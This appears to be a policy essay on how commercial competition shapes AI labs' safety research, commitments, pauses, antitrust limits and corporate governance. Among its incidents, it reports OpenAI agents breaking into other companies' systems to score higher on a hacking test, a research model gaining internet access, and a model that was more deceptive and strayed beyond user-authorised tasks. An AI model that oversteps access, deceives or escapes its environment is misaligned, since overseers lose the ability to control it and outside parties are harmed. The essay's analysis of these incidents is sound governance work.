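If companies withhold results because they are commercially valuable, their share of published research should fall as AI becomes more profitable. Three studies are relevant to this prediction: *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025).

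| Study | Sample | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 papers at five AI conferences | 2014 to 2024 | The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences | 1998 to 2022 | The share acknowledging company funding was 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022 |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind |

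Companies can publish more papers even as their share of the total falls. The five conferences in the study by Coakley and colleagues accepted 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. If companies had taken part in 40% of the papers in 2021 and 25% in 2024, their output would still have grown from about 2,650 papers to about 3,000. It would have shrunk only if their share had fallen by more than 45%. The study describes the number of industry papers as falling, but its chart shows only the percentage.

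The funding figures have the same problem. The five conferences grew by 18% between 2020 and 2022. If the ten that Gnewuch and Ruas studied grew as quickly, the number of company-funded papers hardly changed. The company-funded share also began to fall about two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the commercial race that followed the launch can't have started the decline.

Strauss and colleagues counted papers directly, so the drop they found between 2023 and 2024 is harder to explain by growth elsewhere. But the drop extended beyond companies, even though the five big conferences accepted 36% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so part of it may come from gaps in the database. DeepMind's count fell much more steeply than the rest, which fits what its researchers told the Financial Times.

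Labs also publish outside conferences. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large public index of research, so they collected them from the company's website. They counted the equivalent of 62 papers after giving each institution credit only for its own authors. A paper on a company's website isn't equivalent to one at a conference, though, because no independent reviewer has had the chance to ask for missing details.

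The papers that companies do send to conferences have become easier to check. Coakley and colleagues used an AI model to look for seven things that help others repeat an experiment, such as shared code, public data and a description of the hardware. In a check on 160 papers, the model identified company involvement correctly 96% of the time. Among all experimental papers, the proportion that shared both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Academic papers were better documented until 2017, and company papers usually have been since, although the difference over the whole period could be due to chance.

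This could mean that companies have become more open, or that they now submit only work they don't mind sharing. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic work whose code no longer offers a competitive edge. Their detailed results partly support this. From 2022 to 2024, company papers more often explained how the data was divided for training and testing, but at almost every conference academic papers more often shared code, the part a rival could use most quickly.

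### Which risks companies study

Companies might also avoid subjects that could hurt sales. Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which made up 16% of companies' research and 12% of universities'. But companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Among the institutions studied, universities now produced almost all the research on bias and ethics.

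The study also searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise once people are using a model. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones covered any of them. Because the universities published more than twice as many papers, rates give a fairer comparison than totals:

| Subject | Company papers | Per 1,000 | Academic papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 5 | 53 | 15 |
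| Medicine | 9 | 6 | 53 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |

Companies published on misinformation and medicine at well under half the academic rate, but on model errors at twice the academic rate. This makes commercial sense, because customers stop paying for a model that gives made-up answers, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who aren't customers. Commercial incentives explain the neglect of persuasion and addiction less well. A company that profits from heavy use has an obvious reason not to study these topics, but universities neglected them just as much.

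The counts are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The counts also don't show whether research is missing because nobody did it or because a company did it and didn't publish it. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, so they may know a good deal about these harms that they haven't published.

### How university researchers come to depend on companies

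University researchers can fill some of these gaps, but many of them need computers or models that companies control. A $500,000 grant buys 250,000 hours on an AI chip at $2 an hour, enough to run 28 chips for a year. OpenAI spent 10,000 times as much on R&D compute in 2024. A professor with that grant can't test whether a safety method still works in a frontier-size model unless a company lends her computers or gives her access to such a model. She will probably choose a question the company is happy to support, or one she can answer with a small model.

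Her need for data can restrict her further. To find out whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, she would want records of real conversations over many months. Strauss and colleagues say that partnerships with companies typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. Those terms can influence her even if the company never rejects a paper, because she may avoid a project that might leave her with nothing to publish.

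Most new AI PhDs go to industry, and any of her students who want a job at a lab also have reason to work on subjects that labs hire for. The mixed teams that Houssard studied leaned towards industry in both their research questions and their practices. Houssard's paper also cites earlier studies that found AI research was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods.

Company research is also cited much more often. In the sample used by Strauss and colleagues, company papers averaged 78 citations and academic papers averaged 22. A young researcher who wants to be cited may therefore choose topics that interest companies, even if she takes no money from them.

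Even researchers who study the industry's effects on society can have financial ties to it. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. These ties don't show that anyone changed a conclusion, and people who know the industry well are likely to have worked with it.

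The success of large neural networks could also explain the narrowing. They worked far better than most alternatives, so researchers would have crowded into them even without company money. That money may have added research that nobody would otherwise have done. Universities still published on misinformation at about three times the companies' rate, so they haven't simply adopted the companies' priorities.

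Open-weight models make academics less dependent on companies' permission. A university team can download one, examine its internal workings and publish whatever it finds. But the team still can't see how customers use a closed product or repeat a training run that cost a company $100 million.

### Separating safety from commercial secrecy

Labs have good safety reasons to keep some results secret. Instructions for making a model help with a biological attack would be dangerous in public, and nobody could recall them after publication. A lab would often want to hide the same information for commercial reasons, so its silence alone says little about its motives. The useful evidence comes from results that a lab would treat differently depending on which reason mattered more:

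| Result | If safety decides | If commercial interest decides |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper training method of little use to attackers | Publish | Delay or withhold |
| A test in which the lab's own model gives worse medical advice than a rival's | Publish | Withhold |
| A way around a rival's safeguards | Withhold until the rival fixes it | Publish, since it embarrasses the rival |
| A way around the lab's own safeguards | Withhold until fixed | Withhold |

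Reports about DeepMind mostly suggest that it held back research for commercial reasons. Its researchers said it was reluctant to publish useful methods and unflattering comparisons, neither of which would normally help an attacker. Its motives are less clear for research on OpenAI's weaknesses. A former employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped one such paper because it might look like a hostile act. A person close to DeepMind said it didn't block papers on security flaws, but gave the affected company time to fix them first.

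This test is hard to apply because someone must decide which methods are harmless. A cheaper training method lets more people build powerful models, including people who take fewer precautions, so a lab could sincerely withhold it for safety. But the lab would have to explain why its own use of the method, to build a more capable model sooner, was safe. Some labs would answer that the world is safer if a careful developer stays ahead. That may be true, but by that argument every commercial advantage counts as a safety measure, and outsiders could not tell commercial motives from safety motives by looking at what the lab withholds.

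How long a lab keeps research secret could help show whether its reasons are commercial or about safety. Research loses commercial value when rivals catch up, but a recipe for a weapon can stay dangerous for decades. A lab that withheld a training method only because it might help reckless developers could publish the method once an equally capable open-weight model was available.

Whom a lab tells in private is another clue to why it withholds a result from publication. A lab worried about misuse can still share a dangerous finding with a rival's safety team, which needs to protect its own model. The lab has no commercial reason to give that rival a better training method.

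The best evidence of why labs withhold papers would be their own review records, including the reason for each refusal to publish and any estimate of possible misuse or lost revenue. Without those records, the evidence that labs withhold research for commercial reasons comes mainly from a few anonymous researchers at one lab and Sutskever's unusually frank remark about GPT-4. This is enough to doubt a lab that cites only safety, but not enough to estimate how many papers were blocked for each reason.

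### The safety work that labs do publish

Commercial interest can also favour publication. If one lab's model causes a disaster, governments may restrict every lab and customers may avoid them all. A lab that discovers a cheap way to prevent such a disaster therefore gains when its rivals adopt it, but it doesn't gain when they adopt its cheaper training method. This may partly explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish so much on safety. Each lab's safety and reliability papers had far more citations than those of any of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues examined.

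Some of this work is also commercially valuable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. As such methods become more profitable, labs will have more reason to keep them secret, even though other labs could use them to make their own models safer.

Labs also publish reports on the risks of individual models, which Strauss and colleagues left out of their count. These reports can contain information that no university could produce, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests on a model before release. But the company usually chooses which results to include, and it may publish them too late to be useful. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google had released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and quoted a governance expert who called the report "meager". California's SB 53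 now requires frontier developers to publish a report on a new model by the day they release it.

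## How competition puts pressure on safety commitments

Every lab risks losing customers if it delays a model for more safety tests, so each lab's caution depends partly on how cautious it expects its competitors to be. Safety promises are therefore hardest to keep when a competitor is close behind, and several labs have rewritten theirs to take this into account.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

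A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in ability that skipping precautions rarely changes the winner.

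Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

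s = μ ÷ (e × n), or full safety if this comes to more than 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level (s) of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because each team wins less often and so bears less of the risk it adds. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

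More surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely. In the two-team case with maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks. The chance is also 67% if both teams know each other's capability as well. The strongest team then always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity, which is 0.1 for a lead of 0.1 at maximum enmity. Frontier labs are probably closest to this last case, since they publish test scores and can try each other's models on the day of release.

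The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real labs release AI models every few months and the runner-up still has customers. It also assumes that everyone agrees about the danger, so it understates the risks taken by a lab that thinks the danger is small. And it assumes that precautions never improve the product, so it overstates risk-taking when they do. With errors in both directions, the model's percentages aren't forecasts.

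### Two labs and a prize

Suppose two labs are competing for a prize worth 100, which the winner gets only if there is no disaster. If both are careful or both rush, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a lab that rushes against a careful rival has an 80% chance. The risk of disaster is 5% if the winner was careful and 20% if it rushed. If both labs are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. A lab that rushes against a careful rival can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64.

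| What the lab does | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| Fast | 64 | 40 |

The two labs face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each has a higher expected payoff if it rushes, whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each lab's expected payoff is then 40, compared with 47.5 if neither rushed, and the risk of disaster is four times as high.

If the prize were worth 1,000, every number in the table would be ten times as large and the labs would make the same choice, so a bigger market doesn't make labs hastier in this example. How a lab feels about losing matters more. Suppose each lab thinks a rival's safe win is worth 60 to it, perhaps because it wants the world to have the benefits of AI. When both are careful, the rival wins safely 47.5% of the time, which adds 28.5 to the lab's expected payoff of 47.5.

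| What the lab does | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 76 | 57.4 |
| Fast | 75.4 | 64 |

A lab that expects its rival to be careful now does slightly better by being careful too, but a lab that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing. Mutual care and mutual haste are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what the labs expect of each other. Mutual care is stable only if a rival's safe win is worth at least about 58 to a lab. Above 87.5, a lab does better by being careful even if its rival rushes.

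Outside capital probably harms safety most by reducing how much labs value a rival's safe win. A researcher who mainly wants AI to go well might value that outcome almost as much as a safe win by their own lab, but a shareholder who owns only one lab would see almost no value in it. A lab that couldn't pay its compute bills after losing might even give it negative value. Google is a partial exception because it profits when its rival Anthropic does well.

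Repeated races would also help. If each lab responded to a rival's rushing by rushing in every later round, the first lab to rush would gain 16.5 once (in the first table) and lose 7.5 in each later round. By the third later round it would be worse off overall. But this works only if labs can tell when a rival has skimped on safety, and safety tests are much harder to observe than release dates.

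### How the promises changed

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that extra computing for safety has to be diverted from either customers or capabilities research. Keeping the promise would therefore have reduced OpenAI's sales or slowed its capabilities research.

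The share of OpenAI's compute needed to keep the promise should have fallen quickly, because the promise covered only a fifth of the 2023 stock. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, that fifth would be less than 1% of the total after three years. Yet Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

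Competition is a plausible explanation, since chips were scarce and OpenAI was launching products quickly. Internal politics is another, as the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because OpenAI had never published how much compute it had "secured" or how much the team used.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

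A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect the public much less if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But the clause also lets the least careful developer loosen everyone else's standards. Anthropic had allowed itself a similar exception in October 2024, and Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made some measures depend on whether other developers adopted them too. DeepMind has a rich parent company, so rivalry explains these clauses better than a need for outside capital does.

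Anthropic had gone further than the others in 2023. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the new version contained regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of goals that the company itself called nonbinding. It also recast some safeguards as "industry-wide recommendations", meaning measures that would keep risk low if every lab adopted them.

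The newsletter Memorandum reports that a pause now requires both that Anthropic is leading the field and that there is a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic may already be leading, given Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November, but it would still have to decide that the risk of catastrophe was material.

Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argues that if Anthropic alone paused, someone less careful would take the lead. That is correct if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it, but every lab can believe it is the more careful one. Memorandum calls Kaplan's logic coherent and adds that participants in every arms race have used it.

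Investors may also have wanted the change. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, and a rule that might one day halt its main business was an obvious risk for anyone buying shares. The company had no trouble raising money, though, so it probably didn't drop the rule because it was short of cash. Competition and shareholders' interests both gave it reason to drop the rule, and the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

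Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. So Anthropic made its promise when a pause was unlikely and withdrew it as a pause became more likely and far more expensive. This is what one would expect from the example with two labs.

Anthropic later wrote in a June 2026 essay that it expected to slow or pause development "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and it could verify that they had. In Mowshowitz's reading of its October S-1 filing, the company told investors much the same, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even so, Nolan found a warning in the filing that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

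A sincere lab that valued a rival's safe win at 60 would make a conditional promise, since it would want to be careful only if the others were too. An insincere lab would make the same promise, because it requires nothing of the lab until its rivals agree. The steps a company takes alone are better evidence of sincerity. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and by November it had begun working with them. This access could embarrass Anthropic, although it doesn't slow research.

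In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described some further voluntary measures as first steps towards rules he wants Congress to pass. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't really argue for it.

### When labs slowed down anyway

If competition always won, no lab would stop training or cancel a release while its rivals carried on. OpenAI did both in 2026.

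In July OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a hacking test. Altman told a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and had forced OpenAI to pause training. On August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported that month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, in training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

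Incidents best explain the timing of these pauses, since OpenAI stopped in direct response to failures of its own systems. Staff were also pressing for a slowdown, and the petition for one had appeared in July, but that pressure doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI paused on those dates. Fear of how regulators or investors would react probably made the decisions easier. OpenAI was raising money at the time, and another breach could have cost it far more than a short pause.

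The pauses were also fairly cheap. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. If the September pause had left half of its computers idle for eleven days, it would have wasted about $750 million, or less if OpenAI had used some of them to serve customers. Eleven days was also too short for open-weight models to catch up. OpenAI did change how it worked. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and new models must pass a review before staff can use them.

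OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is stronger evidence. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI cancelled the release even though no public disaster had forced it to and its rivals were still selling their models.

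But deception and disobedience also make a model harder to sell, because a company that lets an agent work on its accounts doesn't want one that misreports what it has done. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons for the cancellation, and the episode can't show what it would do if a dangerous model were also an excellent product. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the cancellation seems to have set OpenAI back about a month.

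Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint was refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. It had a contract worth up to $200 million and wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government insisted on using Claude without these restrictions. Dario Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of Claude. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

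The contract was worth only about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of the year. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because companies that work for the military might stop buying from Anthropic. The company told a court that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. In August a court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic was still fighting the other designation in November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that an appeals court's decision to uphold it remained in force.

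Pressure from regulators can't explain Anthropic's refusal, since the government was demanding the opposite. Pressure from staff can explain some of it, because the company's researchers had made a deal with the Pentagon harder to reach. Anthropic also gained public sympathy, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps that weekend, but the company could hardly have counted on this when it refused. A company acting only in its commercial interest would probably have signed, so the convictions of Anthropic's leaders seem to have mattered.

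Anthropic refused these terms in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given how each would affect its position in the race. Refusing the Pentagon gave up revenue and political favour but didn't slow the next Claude model, as a pause would have. So the company was willing to lose money for a principle but unwilling to risk falling behind. That motive differs from putting profit first, and is arguably harder to restrain.

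### What customers will pay for

Customers can reward care if they prefer products that don't fail. In the example, care becomes the better choice against a careful rival if having a more reliable model makes a careful winner's prize worth about 35% more. Against a fast rival, the prize would have to be worth about 111% more, because a careful lab rarely beats a fast one.

Amodei says competition can encourage labs to adopt responsible practices, mostly through hiring, and calls this a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He says the approach works best for a lab that is ahead, though being ahead also speeds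 up the whole field. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, since it presents Anthropic's commercial success as good for safety.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) helps explain which risks customers are likely to care about by distinguishing accidents that hurt a product's buyer from accidents that hurt other people. Market forces already discourage the first kind, because buyers stop buying, but they do much less about the second, particularly catastrophes. A bank, for example, will pay extra for an agent that doesn't lose its money but has little reason to do so for one that doesn't help a stranger make a weapon.

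Business customers, who bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, probably strengthen a lab's incentive to fix errors, deception and disobedience in its models. This covers some of what safety researchers worry about, since a model that hides its mistakes from an accountant may also hide them from its developers. But it doesn't cover malicious customers using a well-behaved model, or dangers that arise inside a lab before there are any customers.

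### What could make a promise hold

Audits would help most if labs already prefer to be careful when their rivals are. In the second table, where a rival's safe win is worth 60, good evidence that the other lab isn't rushing is enough to make each lab choose care, without any penalty for rushing. In the first table, evidence alone changes nothing, because a lab gains even more by rushing when it knows its rival is being careful. The penalty for rushing would have to exceed 21 there before both labs chose care regardless of what they expected of each other.

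Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to supply that evidence. They would check whether a lab follows its own commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished models. An evaluator who sees only a finished model can't tell whether a research agent escaped its test environment earlier. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

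At the end of September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Until it does, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can leave, though it would have to do so publicly.

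In the race model, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger usually rises as teams learn about each other's capabilities. An auditor who told every lab how close its rivals were to a breakthrough might therefore start the rush the audit was meant to prevent. It would be safer for auditors to share information about incidents and test methods, and to limit reports on progress to whether each lab has stayed within the agreed limits.

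Promises to devote compute to safety are hard to check even with good access. Cloud companies can often see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that safety research is much harder to distinguish from capability research, and that some work counts as both. An auditor of OpenAI's 20% pledge would have had to decide whether training a chatbot to follow instructions counted as safety research.

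The amount of compute a lab spends on safety still matters if anyone can measure it. Gan models a lab that spends 5% of its compute on safety and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 51%, but customers get 11.5% less service than they would have received. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures come from an assumed scenario. The model also has only one lab and represents its rivals as a deadline, so it leaves out the customers a real lab might lose to them.

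California's SB 53 makes safety commitments more expensive to break by requiring large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore requires labs to change their commitments openly rather than quietly ignore them, but it doesn't prevent revisions like Anthropic's.

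It is hard to imagine a fine large enough to change the outcome of the race. If the prize were as large as Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation, a penalty of 21% of the prize would be $273 billion. The power to stop a release could work at much lower odds of detection. Against a fast rival, rushing is worth 40 and care is worth 19, so if a fast lab gets nothing when an auditor blocks its model, a 53% chance of being blocked is enough to make care the better choice. The chance needed would be lower if the careful lab could win the prize when the auditor blocked its rival.

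In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A law would bind the other American labs too, which would solve the problem that he says prevents Anthropic from slowing down alone. It would also suit Anthropic because the company already does some of what the law would require, while a smaller rival might find compliance much harder to afford.

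Another proposal, from Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, is to require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer could inspect them, charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Each developer would also have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their disasters. Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays, and Trout says it would reduce harm only if the insurer's inspections outweighed that effect. It would also be hard to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

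### Agreements between labs, and the law against them

The labs could also make safety commitments to each other, and they already cooperate in modest ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and several labs share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists further options for labs, including reporting near-misses to each other, pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a threshold.

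Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how a pause might work. When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer would stop work on it and tell the other labs, which would stop developing similar models. Work would resume once someone had found a way to make the capability safe. The scheme could be purely voluntary, run through an auditor that each lab hires separately, or based on a formal agreement.

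A formal agreement between labs is the most dependable kind of joint pause and the most likely to be illegal. US competition law forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. The details that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notice to rivals and consequences for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement exists.

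Safety may not be a defence if labs are sued under competition law for agreeing to pause. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US competition law. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't customers. But the labs would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm, so they could decide against a pause that a court would eventually have allowed.

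Enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of an agreed pause. In the earlier example of a lab whose costs grew fivefold each year, an industry-wide pause turned a $15 billion shortfall in the third year into a $5 billion surplus. A pause could be very profitable for the companies that agreed to it, while customers would wait longer for better models. It could also protect the leaders from competition if newcomers had to stop too.

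The problem became real on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

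Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, and nobody had announced any terms. But if replying to an essay can lead to a lawsuit, lawyers will worry much more about a meeting on training schedules. Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government to mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, speaking for himself, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI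 Frontier*.

Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives labs several ways to work together on safety, with different amounts of protection and oversight. Sharing a test for bioweapons knowledge, for instance, doesn't keep any product off the market. The legal difficulty is mostly with agreements about the speed of development, which are the ones that would change labs' incentives to race.

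Felstead opposes a general exemption too. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors in 2026, to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. That would only partly reassure the labs, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. The better solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at a given threshold, because developers that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring with each other.

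Neither guidance nor an American law would bind Chinese labs. Amodei's plan addresses them only in its third step, when democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones, and he admits that compliance would be hard to verify. Until then, the American labs' lead limits how long they can safely wait. If the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated for hacking ability, a two-month pause would use up about a third of the lead. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei says would greatly reduce the danger, would use up all of it unless the Chinese labs also slowed down.

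## Corporate structures meant to limit the pull of profit

When investors, rivals or customers press an ordinary company to hurry, its chief executive decides whether to give in, under a board that shareholders elect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given part of this control to people who are supposed to put the public's interest first. Both are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must consider more than profit.

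### What a public benefit corporation must do

Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight a public benefit corporation's board should give each interest. If a model would earn $5 billion but might help someone build a weapon, the board could reasonably cancel it or sell it. The state's courts accept the board's decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and didn't choose something that no sensible person would approve.

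Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. They must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million of shares. At Anthropic's IPO price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so some of its researchers could probably bring a case. But a researcher who sued to stop a profitable release would have to pay lawyers and would probably lose, and winning would lower the value of her own shares.

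PBC status therefore helps directors justify delaying a model for safety when shareholders complain about lost sales, but it does much less to restrain directors who rush, since they have little to fear from anyone. Anthropic similarly said in 2023 that the legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. Partly for this reason, it created a trust to choose some of its directors.

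### OpenAI's search for capital

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders said this freed it from any "need to generate financial return". Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI couldn't offer investors a return or give researchers equity to match what Google paid.

In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, and it set up a company that could take investment but remained under the nonprofit's control. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

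The cap determined who would get an enormous profit, but it did little to weaken the incentive to make one. An investor who has made five times their money and can make up to 100 times wants growth as much as any other shareholder. The restraint had to come from the nonprofit's board, which had no obligation to investors. Only a minority of board members could own stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where their interests conflicted with the mission.

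On November 17, 2023, the board used its main power and dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new AI lab and said it had jobs for everyone else at OpenAI.

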